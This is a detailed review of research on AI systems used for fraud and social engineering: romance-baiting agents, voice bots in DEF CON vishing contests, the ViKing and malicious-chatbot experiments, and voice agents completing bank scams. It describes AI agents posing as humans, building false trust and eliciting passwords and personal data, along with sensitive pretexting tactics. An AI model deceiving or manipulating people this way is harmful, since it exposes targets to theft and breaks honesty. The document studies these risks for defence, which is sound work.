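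People forgive these lapses partly because they have them too. Most people have forgotten a name, and few would first suspect that someone who forgot theirs was a computer program. An agent can make errors and still keep up the deception if they look like ordinary human ones, but reading out a placeholder is much harder to explain away than forgetting a name.

The trial's design also made it easy for participants to forgive the agent's mistakes. The researchers had told them that both partners were people and had asked them to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day. Somebody who found the second introduction odd couldn't just stop replying, as a stranger on a dating app could. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't say how well the agent would hold people's interest in the early stage, when many real targets drop out.

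A week also doesn't show what would happen over three months. By then the agent would be working from about 90 daily summaries, each of which could omit a detail that the target remembers. Models can now take in much more text at once than was practical for this agent, so a newer one might need far fewer summaries. No published trial of comparable design has tested this on people yet. The researchers also note that a real syndicate may not need its agent to keep going for months, because the trust-building stage only has to last until a senior fraudster takes over.

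### What adapts and what stays fixed

Both agents were adaptive in a fairly narrow sense. People chose the goal and the persona before the first message, and neither changed after that. In the week-long trial, they had also set an agenda for each day, based on real scam playbooks. The language model supplied the wording and made small tactical choices, such as which question to ask next, how to answer a doubt, or whether to sympathise or change the subject. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes an agent that also plans its approach across several turns.

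An agent of this kind still needs people to devise the fraud, but that is unlikely to hold the syndicates back because they already have playbooks that work.

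## Can AI callers do what penetration testers do?

Companies pay some penetration testers to test their staff instead of their computers. The testers phone employees under false names to find out what they will give away. Criminal callers use similar methods, with "a live person steering the conversation", in the words of the security firm Mandiant, quoted in the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026).

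AI callers have competed directly against professional testers once, in 2024. The AI got more answers, but the humans narrowly won on points. The people who picked up the phone didn't know they were part of a contest, which is rare in this field. But the contest was very small, and people had planned the AI's calls.

### What the client agrees to

In an authorised test, the organisation consents, but the employees who get the calls usually don't. Someone senior enough to approve the test signs a contract, and few others know about it, because a warning would change how staff behave. The contract's written rules of engagement typically set out whom the testers may call and when, which identities they may assume, what they may ask for, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. They also usually cover what happens to any real passwords or personal data the testers obtain.

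What counts as success in a penetration test depends on what the client is worried about. In *Scam (increasingly) likely*, an article on IBM's own site, Kosinski interviews Stephanie Carruthers, who runs such tests for IBM's clients. Some clients ask her team to phone the help desk, pose as an employee and get that employee's password reset. She says the team has succeeded every time. The article doesn't give the number of calls this took, and a single careless reset is enough to succeed, so her record is good evidence that help desks are weak but weaker evidence of how skilled the callers were.

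Clients also want to know whether anybody notices the intrusion. In The CyberWire's 2024 podcast interview *Let's talk Social Engineering*, Carruthers describes a test of a building in which her team met its objectives so easily that it started trying to get caught. Staff waved at a colleague while he wheeled equipment around the site.

### From research to exit

*Security in IS and social engineering* (2024), a survey in French, divides an attack into six phases: choosing a goal, gathering information, preparing, building trust, exploiting that trust, and debriefing the target. For a phone call, it helps to split the conversation itself into smaller steps.

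| Stage | What the caller can prepare | What the caller must improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Almost everything, including names, software and company jargon | Little, unless the company's situation changes |
| Choice of pretext | An identity and a reason for calling, plus a spare | A switch of pretext after a refusal |
| Opening | The introduction | Adjustments to whoever picks up |
| Rapport | A few safe topics | Nearly all of it, since it depends on what the person says |
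| Elicitation | A list of things to find out, in a sensible order | When to ask for more, and what to do with half an answer |
| Handling of doubt | Answers to likely questions | Answers to unlikely ones, and the decision to give up |
| Exit | A reason to end the call | The right moment, and some reassurance if the person is uneasy |

Research often determines whether the later stages can succeed. *Vishing*, Wintermeyer's eyewitness account of the 2025 calling contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, reports that weak teams had phone numbers that led to voicemail and didn't know the terms staff used. One strong caller posed as an assistant manager at a fast food chain, identified her branch by its number, as staff there do, and said it had run out of cheese. In one of Carruthers' client tests, her team found the company's password-reset instructions online, including what the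 help desk would ask for, and the first call worked.

*Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data* (2023) offers the explanation that people examine a familiar story less closely than an unfamiliar one, so fewer of its details have to match what they already believe. The caller therefore picks false details that fit the true ones.

Testers disagree somewhat about how inventive a pretext should be. Carruthers says that posing as the IT help desk is boring but works year after year. *What the Swarm brought home from DEF CON 34* (2026), an account of that year's conference by the security firm CovertSwarm, also favours simple stories. Carruthers's husband JC, who runs a security consultancy, prefers novelty. He recalls a contestant who posed as the founder of a Mexican wrestling federation looking for premises, which gave him a reason to ask a property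 company about building security. Both this story and the help desk story make the caller's questions seem normal. *What DEF CON 34’s social engineering challenge revealed about trust*, a blog post by the company OneSource, makes the same point about callers who posed as new employees. A new employee can plausibly need to ask which messaging software the company uses, a question that would sound suspicious from a stranger.

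### Why people answer

Writers on social engineering draw heavily on the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* (1984) describes six tendencies: people return favours, stay consistent with what they have already said or done, follow what others do, agree with people they like, defer to authority, and want what is scarce. *Internet-based Social Engineering Attacks, Defenses and Psychology* (2022), a survey of research, links persuasion in online attacks to the first five. It treats urgency as a separate technique that makes people less likely to notice deceptive details.

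Christopher Hadnagy turned ideas like these into a manual for testers, *Social Engineering: The Art of Human Hacking* (2010), which *The Shadow of Fraud* (2024) counts among the early literature. Kevin Mitnick, a former hacker, and William Simon had taught mostly through stories in *The Art of Deception* (2002). In one of them, a caller says he is a cable splicer stuck with a miserable repair job and asks a phone company clerk for restricted information. She has had bad days at work herself, so she bends the rules. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (2021) attributes her decision to a sense of duty to help and a liking for people similar to herself. The caller could have prepared nearly all of his approach in advance.

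Elicitation depends more on listening. In *Inside DEF CON's Social Engineering Village*, a podcast from the data removal company DeleteMe, a contestant called Teresa describes her method. She posed as IT support and offered guesses for people to confirm or correct, which takes less effort than answering an open question. She had also prepared a question about what their employee badges looked like, and she judged from how readily one man answered that it was worth asking him. He had two badges with him and described both.

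Callers can also prepare for suspicious targets. According to *User Awareness Measurement Through Social Engineering* (2011), a good social engineer predicts the target's questions and prepares answers. Contestants often respond to suspicion by calling someone else. A team of high school students told DeleteMe that their first target refused at once, but the next person answered everything without checking who they were.

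This habit favours software, which can dial the next number without getting discouraged. It works less well against a company with a single help desk, where one refusal may put everyone else on guard. Wintermeyer describes a Southwest Airlines employee who chatted freely, realised after a few questions that he was saying too much, hung up and raised the alarm.

How the caller ends the call is partly an ethical matter. In the French survey's model, the caller finishes by returning the target to a calm or positive mood, so that the target doesn't feel guilty. A criminal has a different reason to do this, since someone who feels fine about a call is unlikely to report it.

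Rapport and elicitation require the most improvisation. Both consist of conversation, and composing the next line of a conversation is what language models do. Research and the choice of pretext can happen days earlier, and people can do both for the model, as they mostly have in the contests so far.

### The calling contest at DEF CON

According to the Daily Dot, Hadnagy launched the contest in 2009. Stephanie and JC Carruthers have run it since 2022. According to DEF CON's official description, *SEC Vishing Competition*, teams of up to three people phone real companies from a soundproof booth in front of an audience. Each team has 22 minutes to make as many calls and collect as many objectives, or flags, as it can.

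The list has about 25 flags, such as which operating system or antivirus software someone uses, or how the company disposes of old keycards. The most serious request is for the target to open a particular web page. In an attack, such a page could install malicious software, but the contest's page shows a joke error message, which the target reads out.

Unlike a penetration tester's client, the companies called in the contest haven't agreed to be tested. *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks* (McKay) reports that the organisers don't warn the companies beforehand, because a warning might affect the result, and don't tell them afterwards, to protect the employees who answered. The organisers therefore bar callers from asking for passwords or sensitive personal data, using fear, or posing as the police. Wintermeyer considers the ban on pressure and fear the contest's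 biggest departure from reality. Hackfest (2024), a similar Canadian contest, tells competitors to avoid anything that seems unethical and disqualifies them for a second rule violation.

JC says the contest follows a real campaign almost exactly, except that it ends when the caller gets the information. A professional team would use that information in its next attack.

The final scores measure more than talking. In 2025, judges also awarded points for teams' prior research and for costumes that matched their pretexts, such as a pilot's uniform for calls to an airline.

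Unskilled callers often do well too. Wintermeyer estimates that about 30% of the 2025 calls ended quickly and the rest produced something. DEF CON's Social Engineering Community Village also runs "cold calls", in which audience members phone a stranger with no preparation. They get five minutes and three objectives, and Carruthers finds it "kind of terrifying" how often they succeed. An AI caller could therefore collect many flags while being far less skilled than a professional.

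### Seventeen flags against twelve

The 2024 match was named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Stephanie and JC Carruthers, competing for the first time in almost 11 years, faced a set of voice bots. Perry Carpenter, who works for the security training company KnowBe4, and Lisa Flynn, a human systems engineer, built the bots. Each side had 22 minutes.

Carpenter (2024) gives the scores in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, a post on KnowBe4's blog. The bots collected 17 flags and the humans 12, but harder flags were worth more, and the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450. The humans averaged 125 points per flag and the bots about 85, so one more flag for the bots could have reversed the result.

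The humans' pretext let them ask for valuable information at the start of a call, while the bots worked up to it. Carpenter argues that the targets trusted the humans and the bots equally, and that a better strategy could simply be written into the bots' instructions. Instructions could plausibly supply the strategy, but a skilled caller might also sense during a call that someone is ready for a bigger question, and instructions written in advance may not capture that judgement.

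The match was also partly a contest between two human plans, because Carpenter and Flynn had devised the bots' pretexts, and each bot worked from instructions of about 1,500 words. The bots handled the conversation themselves, and they kept up with experienced testers in doing so.

Carruthers, their opponent, agrees. She told Kosinski that she had gone in "really cocky" and expected the bot to fumble, but she thought it did "fantastic". It used different voices and tactics on different calls and persuaded people to visit websites. Her praise is better evidence than the builders' own, although she also organises the contest and works in the same industry.

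It is less clear how much the builders did during the match. Carpenter told his podcast audience that he and Flynn were "running the bots", which could mean starting each call or choosing a new pretext after each failure. If they chose the new pretexts, they, not the bots, were making one of the main decisions that a human caller makes under pressure.

Carpenter also writes that the people who answered had "no inkling" they were talking to a machine, and that the bot passed the Turing test. The audience could hear that nobody challenged the voice. But the organisers don't debrief the people called, so someone might have suspected a bot and answered anyway.

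### Battle of the Bots

In 2025, the organisers added a contest for AI callers only. Five teams took part, and DirectDefense, the security firm that won, describes its entry in *Hacking the Human Voice*. The firm connected a commercial service for automated business calls to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and prepared three agents with different personalities. One agent convinced a person to open the test web page and read back the error code. Wintermeyer, who was in the audience, also reports that a bot got someone to open a page.

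He describes the other calls less favourably. One bot was insulting, and others kept repeating the same question. The biggest problem was that the bots often took several seconds to reply, so some teams had them apologise in advance for an invented fault on the line. DirectDefense says its own system responded in under 0.8 seconds. That may be true of the winning entry, but the firm doesn't say whether it measured the silence the target heard.

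People had some control over these bots too. DirectDefense says the agents had to work "without any human intervention during the calls", and the rules barred operators from speaking. But operators could listen live, switch between agents and "intervene if necessary". The firm doesn't say whether they ever did. The software evidently held the conversations, but a fully autonomous system would also have to decide for itself when to replace a struggling agent with a better one.

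The judges also considered technical innovation and creativity, so the first-place bot didn't necessarily collect the most flags. That year's human teams called on a different day, so their results aren't directly comparable with the bots'.

In the main contest that year, the organisers also tried the reverse, asking human callers to pretend to be bots and to announce at the start that the call was automated. Wintermeyer writes that this worked surprisingly well. Many people asked no critical questions, and some gave the supposed machine commands, such as telling it to repeat itself. Because a human was still choosing the words, the result is weak evidence of how well a real bot would do, but it suggests that people don't always hang up when a call sounds automated.

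### How far the results go

The 2024 match is far too small to rank the two sides. If they were equally good, and each of the 29 flags was as likely to go to one as to the other, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 12 would still occur about 46% of the time. Real flags are even less informative because they come in clusters. A talkative employee may give away five in a row, so a side that happens to reach two such people will look highly skilled.

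A fair trial would randomly assign each phone number on a single list to one side, but the accounts of the match don't describe any such procedure. They also don't give the number of calls each side made, so we can't calculate a success rate per call.

Nobody can check the scoring afterwards either. The organisers don't record the calls, because doing so without consent could break wiretapping law. McKay reports that two academics listened in to collect data in 2024, but the detailed accounts of the bots come mostly from people who built them or competed against them. KnowBe4 and DirectDefense both sell protection against this kind of attack, so they have a reason to make it sound alarming.

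The name of a web browser is useful to an attacker, but an employee who reveals it loses nothing personally and may not think of it as secret. At the 2026 contest, OneSource's writer heard employees say that their security training had taught them not to share sensitive information, and then answer questions about their employer's software and procedures. Those employees might well have refused to give a password. Getting employees to open the web page is a better test, because a real attacker might want them to open an unknown page on a stranger's instructions.

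The contests' great strength is that the targets were at work and didn't expect a test. Volunteers in controlled trials such as the ViKing experiment know they are in a study, and may play along or be unusually alert. The small numbers hardly matter for showing what is possible, because one success is enough. AI callers can get real employees to answer a stranger's questions and open a web page, and by 2025 small teams could build such callers from commercial parts.

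That is most of what matters for the cost view, but the skill view needs more evidence. The bots were competitive with two professionals for 22 minutes, but on tasks that unprepared audience members can also manage. A harder contest might have shown that either the professionals or the bots were better. The bots' technology is also now dated.

The events of 2026 have done little to settle this question. The Social Engineering Community, which runs the village, listed another Battle of the Bots for that August, but the accounts by OneSource and CovertSwarm give no scores for AI callers. A student contest the same year targeted a fictional pharmacy (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). Its rules, published by Temple University, allowed only synthetic voices in the calls and let students use AI to write their personas and scripts. The contest therefore tested how well people use AI tools, and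 it did not test them on unsuspecting employees.

Professional testers may be better placed to answer this. The abstract of ONE Conference's *Vishing At Scale* describes a talk by a tester who had personally made more than a thousand vishing calls and now runs automated voice agents against large companies and government bodies. According to the abstract, the agents are persistent, can make many calls at once, and can send a text or email during a conversation, but humans still do better at some things. It also says that this was not a controlled study. A testing firm could run one, because its clients can consent to recording and to more serious objectives, such as a password reset, and the firm could assign each phone number at random to a human or an AI.

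## Do people comply with AI deceivers in controlled trials?

Many people do what an AI deceiver asks in controlled trials. In the first live phone experiment, a third of the most heavily warned participants still gave up a secret. In a week-long text trial, nearly half installed an app because an AI posing as a new friend suggested it. But the requests were mild, and people had almost nothing to lose by agreeing. Only the text trial compared the AI with human deceivers in live conversation.

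### Secrets that belong to somebody else

For the ViKing experiment, Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company, with the company's details on screen, and took three phone calls from ViKing. In two of the calls, ViKing asked only for public information, such as the address for a parcel. In the other, it asked for a secret, either the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number (the US identity number that fraudsters use to impersonate people). For that call, ViKing posed as the head of a partner company, as IT support or as the personnel department.

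Participants didn't know that the callers were machines or that any of the calls were attacks, and the calls came in random order. Including harmless calls was a good idea, because if every call had been an attack, a participant could have protected the company by refusing every caller.

Participants did know how careful a secretary should be. The researchers ran the experiment with four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. Each row of the table adds to the instructions in the row above and includes 20 participants for each secret.

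| Instructions | Gave phone number | Gave social security number | Gave password | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 (77%) |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 (58%) |
| Examples of sensitive information | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 (38%) |
| Fraudsters have already attacked this company by phone | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 (33%) |

Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) revealed the secret. That overall rate depends on how many people got each warning, so the separate rows are more useful.

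The 77% in the top row is weak evidence of deception. Those participants were supposed to help callers and had no rule against telling them anything. A secretary who gives a partner company the chief executive's number may just be following instructions. The 33% in the bottom row is more worrying, because those participants had such a rule, a list of examples that covered the caller's request, and a reason to expect an attack. With only 60 people, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from 23% to 46%.

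When the instructions included a general rule about sensitive information, the number of people who disclosed the password fell from 14 to 8, but the number who gave out the phone number barely changed. That number fell only when the instructions listed the phone number as an example. A plausible explanation is that most people probably know a password is secret, while a boss's phone number looks like something a secretary is there to give out. The groups had only 20 people each, so these details could easily be noise, but the explanation would be cheap for a company to act on.

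The stronger warnings also led some participants to refuse to share public information with the harmless callers, or to send those callers to somebody else.

About half of the 116 people who kept the secret refused outright. Another 48 deferred, usually by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email, and ViKing hung up. Some of its failures therefore reflect its instructions to give up easily. A more persistent system would have taken the transfer and might have succeeded more often, though it might also have aroused more suspicion.

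People who trusted the caller tended to comply more, but some complied without trusting it. One participant who worked for an IT company wrote that staff there never give out the chief executive's number by phone, especially to somebody who doesn't know the executive's name. This participant had given ViKing the number anyway, and added, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing." A deceiver doesn't have to be fully believed, because people also comply out of politeness or because they feel it is their job.

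The percentages may mislead for several reasons. The groups took part one after another, without random assignment, so they may have differed in ways other than the warning, though the fall from 77% to 33% is probably too large for this to explain. All the participants had told Prolific that they were willing to join studies involving deception, which could have made them more alert than ordinary people. They earned £12 an hour, and the paper describes no bonus for keeping a secret, whereas a real secretary who gives away a password might lose their job.

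### Secrets that belong to the target

Role-players may give away an invented company's secrets because they lose nothing by doing so. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, avoided this problem by trying to collect people's own details. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, nine of which had secret instructions to gather personal information. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but thought the researchers only wanted to hear about the experience, so the deception was about the chatbot's purpose.

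More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something personal. Only 24% did so when an ordinary online form invited them to share similar details in return for a more personalised chat. More than 80% of the chatbot users responded to every request for information, compared with 6% of those who saw the form.

The form is the closest thing in any of these trials to a fixed script, but the comparison is far from a clean test of whether adapting to the target matters. The form asked for everything at once before the chat began, so people could easily see what they were handing over and skip it, whereas a chatbot asks in the middle of a conversation and can ask again. Isolating the effect of adaptation would have required another chatbot that asked a fixed list of questions regardless of the answers. Neither the ViKing experiment nor the week-long text trial has such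 a comparison either, so it remains unclear how much of the compliance comes from adaptation and how much from asking alone.

Zhan and colleagues also ran three chatbots without the secret instructions. These chatbots collected almost nothing, but they rarely asked for anything, so their results mostly show how little people volunteer.

The researchers removed 30 participants who had barely interacted with their chatbot, some of whom may have been the most suspicious people in the study. Their removal makes little difference, because the disclosure rate would still be above 80% even if all 30 had met malicious chatbots and told them nothing.

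The malicious chatbots used three approaches. One openly asked for personal details, another helped with the person's request before asking, and a third also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality. The sympathetic version collected less personal information than the other two, but participants thought it was less of a privacy risk and trusted it about as much as the harmless chatbots.

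Participants also seem to have lied less to the sympathetic chatbot. The researchers checked some participants' answers against their Prolific records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Four of them had talked to a sympathetic chatbot, 33 to one that used either of the other two malicious approaches, and three to a harmless one. The paper's abstract describes social strategies as the most effective, which is true for getting accurate answers without arousing suspicion but not for getting as many answers as possible. A fraudster would probably care more about accuracy and avoiding suspicion, since a false password is useless.

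The lies are also reassuring about the experiment. Many of these people had falsified facts that Prolific already held, such as their age. They evidently thought they might need protection from the chatbot, and didn't assume that a university study must be safe.

Participants mostly disclosed unremarkable details, most often their age, hobbies and country. They disclosed sensitive details such as health conditions and income less often, which may be because they held back or because the chatbots didn't ask. A fraudster could still use a target's job and hobbies to prepare a better pretext for a later call.

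### The AI against a human partner

Neither of these experiments included a human deceiver, so they can't show whether an AI is better or worse than a person at getting people to comply. The romance-baiting trial by Gressel and colleagues can in principle. The researchers told volunteers from their university and its networks that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer then exchanged WhatsApp messages for seven days with two partners, an AI agent and a person, believing that both were people.

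The AI and human partners worked from the same general plan, and the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the humans with 18%.

The final analysis included only 22 volunteers, so these rates represent ten people for the AI and four for the humans. The 95% confidence intervals are about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the humans. Their overlap doesn't settle whether the rates differ, because the same 22 people met both partners, and comparing the intervals discards information by treating them as two separate groups.

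Some people install anything a friend suggests and others never do, and neither group helps show which partner was more convincing. A better analysis therefore uses only the volunteers who complied with exactly one partner. Their number depends on how many people complied with both.

Suppose that all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's. Then six people complied only with the AI and nobody complied only with the human. If the partners were really equally convincing, each of those six could have gone either way, like a coin flip, and the probability that all six would go the same way is

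$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

That would be fairly good evidence that the AI got more compliance. But if nobody complied with both partners, then ten people complied only with the AI and four only with the human, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. If three of the four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, the figure is 7%. We can't tell from the two compliance rates how many people complied with both, so the evidence could be anywhere from reasonable to weak.

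The evidence on trust is stronger. After the week, the volunteers filled in questionnaires about each partner, and the AI's overall trust score was higher, by a margin that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time ($p = 0.007$). This p-value appears next to the compliance rates in the paper's abstract, but it applies only to trust. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and feelings of connection, and less certain on perceived reliability.

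### Was the comparison fair?

The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle game. Some of the volunteers might have wanted a productivity app, whoever recommended it, and had no interest in puzzles. A larger trial would have narrowed the intervals but not fixed this problem. The researchers could have fixed it by swapping the apps for half of the volunteers. The problem mostly doesn't affect the trust scores, which is another reason to give them more weight.

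The human partners were also fairly weak competition for the AI, since they were briefly trained university staff who took part as one of their ordinary duties. Gressel and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate of what a real syndicate could do, although it isn't clear that fear of punishment makes scam workers better conversation partners.

The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. They might have trusted it more because it was more available, or written to it more because they already liked it. A person with other work can't keep up with a program that is always ready to chat. The comparison may still be fair in practice, because real scam workers handle dozens of conversations at once and have even less attention to give each target. But the AI's individual messages weren't necessarily more persuasive than a person's.

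The required daily contact probably raised both compliance rates, but its effect on the gap between them is harder to guess. If contact had been optional, many volunteers might have dropped the human partner by the third day, which would have widened the AI's lead, or they might have dropped both partners.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. They treat the withdrawals as unrelated to the study. That is reasonable for checking whether the study harmed anyone, but less so for estimating compliance, because losing interest is one of the main ways real targets escape. If all ten are counted as people who wouldn't have installed either app, the compliance rates fall to 31% for the AI and 13% for the humans.

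The volunteers also had reason to trust both partners because a university had introduced them. Scammers can't offer such an introduction, so a stranger who texts the wrong number starts with much less trust.

Together, these results make it fairly likely that the AI was at least as good at this task as the people it competed against. That supports the cost view, but not the stronger forms of the skill view.

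### When the researchers play the victim

Some success rates in this field don't measure compliance. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built voice agents that could talk on the phone while operating a web browser. They ran five scams five times each, and nine of the 25 runs (36%) succeeded. This figure is the share of runs that succeeded, not the share of people who fell for an AI scam.

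The researchers played a "credulous" victim themselves. In the call they describe, the victim responds to the first request for a username and password with a puzzled "What?" and then hands them over. They state that they tested the actions a scam requires, not persuasion. The 36% success rate therefore doesn't measure how many people would comply, and the 64% of runs that failed aren't evidence that anyone resisted.

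Many failures happened because the agent misheard a username or password, and others because the bank's website was hard to navigate. The bank transfer took 26 browser actions, and the agent completed it once in five attempts.

The experiment is still relevant because it covers a part of fraud that the compliance trials leave out. ViKing only had to obtain the password, but a thief also has to use it, and often needs to get a one-time code from the target and enter it before it expires. Fang and colleagues checked the outcome on real services, including whether money had actually moved at Bank of America. By late 2024, an agent could sometimes keep a victim talking while it moved money out of their account. That agent used GPT-4o, and speech recognition and web browsing have both improved a lot since then, so a current agent would probably fail less often.

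### Judging a call from the outside

Heiding and colleagues recruited 4,100 people, chosen to represent American adults who use the internet, for the largest study of AI phone fraud. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, rated the caller and indicated whether they would do what the caller asked. No participant talked with an AI. The callers used five stories: a problem with a credit card, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a police call involving a grandmother, and a sister in distress.

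Across all five stories, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The highest rate, 36.1%, was for the distressed sister, whose voice the researchers had made with cloning software.

Including the unsure answers makes these figures hard to compare with those from a live trial, because a person who is unsure hasn't sent any money. On a real call, an adaptive caller could respond to the hesitation, perhaps with a reason to hurry, and the target could hang up and ring their actual sister. A recording allows neither, so the true rate for a live call could be higher or lower than the survey figure. It is also hard to imagine panic while rating a clip at a computer. Respondents can think calmly about what they would do, which a fake emergency is meant to prevent.

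The cloned voice may also explain less of the result than it seems to. It probably didn't belong to each listener's own sister, since that would have required recordings from many families. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' summary, reports that an ordinary human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%, which is nearly as high. Much of the difference between the stories may therefore come from what the caller said. A fair test of cloning would play the same plea in a cloned voice and in an unfamiliar one.

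The same summary gives an odds ratio of 5.33 for the distressed sister compared with the credit card story. If that figure comes from a simple comparison of the two groups, about 10% of people complied with the credit card story, and people were less than four times as likely to comply with the sister.

The survey probably ranks the stories more reliably than it predicts how many people would fall for them. Listeners may be reluctant to admit gullibility or willing to play along with a researcher, but either tendency should affect all five stories similarly. The ranking also matches what one would expect, with appeals to family and charity doing better than familiar stories about account problems. Four of the eight authors work at Meta, which makes one of the six voice models in the study and so has some interest in how dangerous that model looks.

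*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a much smaller study listed by the research centre CISPA, did use voices that people knew. Its 14 participants were seven pairs of relatives or friends. The researchers cloned the voice of one person in a pair and had it call the other, with a caller ID that the other person trusted. They concluded that the combination was highly persuasive, but they give no compliance rate, which would mean little with only seven pairs. The study does include the participants' own account of why the call worked. They thought it would be most effective in a family emergency, which fits the survey's result for the distressed sister. The only immediate defence they could think of was a family codeword that a scammer couldn't guess.

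Email trials record what people did, but they are a step further from conversation because the target receives one message and either clicks or doesn't. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised phishing emails on 101 people. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person helped the AI, against 12% in the control group. With about 25 people in each group, one click changes a rate by four points, so the AI and the experts could differ substantially in skill despite their equal click rates. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, journalists worked with Heiding to test chatbot-written emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The gap between 54% and 11% shows how much the result depends on the emails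 and the people. Neither trial shows how its participants would respond to a caller who could answer their questions.

### Live calls since ViKing

ViKing's technology is now old, so a live trial with current voices could easily find higher compliance. No published trial seems to have used them to ask people for a secret or for money, though a recent political experiment used a similar method.

*Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a *PNAS* study in which about 4,300 American adults discussed politics by phone with AI callers. Whether the caller's voice was male or female made no meaningful difference to how persuasive it was. The callers argued for political positions and did not try to obtain anything that belonged to the listener. The result also might not hold for fraud, where a voice has to fit a pretext.

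The size of the experiment matters more here than its result. It had about 18 times as many participants as the ViKing trial, which shows that researchers can now run thousands of live AI calls under controlled conditions. A deception trial of that size could randomly assign people to a human caller, an adaptive AI or a fixed recording, all using the same pretext and making the same request. That would address most of the objections to the existing trials, except the one about stakes.

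### What the targets stood to lose

Compliance was cheap in every one of these trials.

| Trial | Did the AI adapt to the target? | What counted as success | What the target could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Yes | The target gave away an invented secret | Nothing |
| Zhan and colleagues | Yes | The target revealed a personal detail | A little privacy |
| Gressel and colleagues | Yes | The target installed a harmless app | A few minutes |
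| Fang and colleagues | Yes | The agent completed the theft | Nothing, since the researchers played the victim |
| Heiding and colleagues (phone survey) | No | The listener answered "yes" or "unsure" | Nothing |

Installing the app comes closest to a real risk. The volunteers had no guarantee that it was safe, and they presumably had to find it themselves because the researchers banned links from the chats. Installing it took some trust and a little effort, but sending money to a fake investment platform takes far more of both. The researchers say their compliance rates don't predict financial losses.

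Compliance may fall as the request becomes more serious, even when the consequences are imaginary. Across all four levels of warning, 49 of 80 people gave ViKing the phone number, 40 of 80 the social security number and 35 of 80 the password. Part of this fairly gradual decline has another explanation, because each request came with a different pretext and ViKing's interruptions probably spoiled some of the password calls. People who talked to the malicious chatbots showed a similar pattern, disclosing their age and hobbies far more often than their health and income.

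Real money might make a bigger difference. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had a final sample of 572 people, some of whom had to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT, with another person or not at all. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed what they did with the money.

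This is only indirect evidence about fraud. The participants knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person, and the researchers had promised them that the study involved no deception. The advisers were also only helping with a choice, not inventing an urgent reason to pay as a fraudster would. The romance-baiting trial couldn't test whether trust leads people to hand over money, and this result suggests caution about assuming that it does, since people can enjoy a conversation and rate it highly without letting it affect what they do with £97.

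No ethical trial can take people's savings, and even milder studies avoid serious harm. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) had people talk to an AI with an undisclosed incentive, but it excluded extreme and illegal scenarios and told everyone about the incentive afterwards. Trials could still put more at stake than an invented password without risking anyone's savings. Researchers could give each participant a real £20 bonus, protected by a code, and have the caller try to obtain the code. Anyone who gave it away would lose the bonus until the end of the study, when the researchers would explain the deception and pay everybody. The sums would be small, but participants would have a personal reason to refuse, which they lack when the password is invented.

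## Does skill at persuasion carry over to deception?

Skill at persuasion carries over to some lies better than others. In experiments, AI models have persuaded people of wrong quiz answers and false conspiracy theories about as effectively as they have persuaded them of the truth. But in nearly all of this research, the model made claims about the world and did not have to maintain a false identity. Much of the models' advantage over people also comes from writing a lot quickly, which is less useful on the telephone.

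### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement out of 100, and the researchers compared the ratings after the conversation with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. The average effect was 9.4 points, and several changes to the model raised it:

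| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of the same model (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of a dozen or more draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
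| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot. A change in post-training alone affected persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also trained a second model to predict which draft reply would shift the person's opinion most. Using it to choose replies made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop.

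Giving the model personal information, including someone's existing views, age and politics, made little difference to how persuasive it was. The experiments didn't test whether such details make a pretext more believable.

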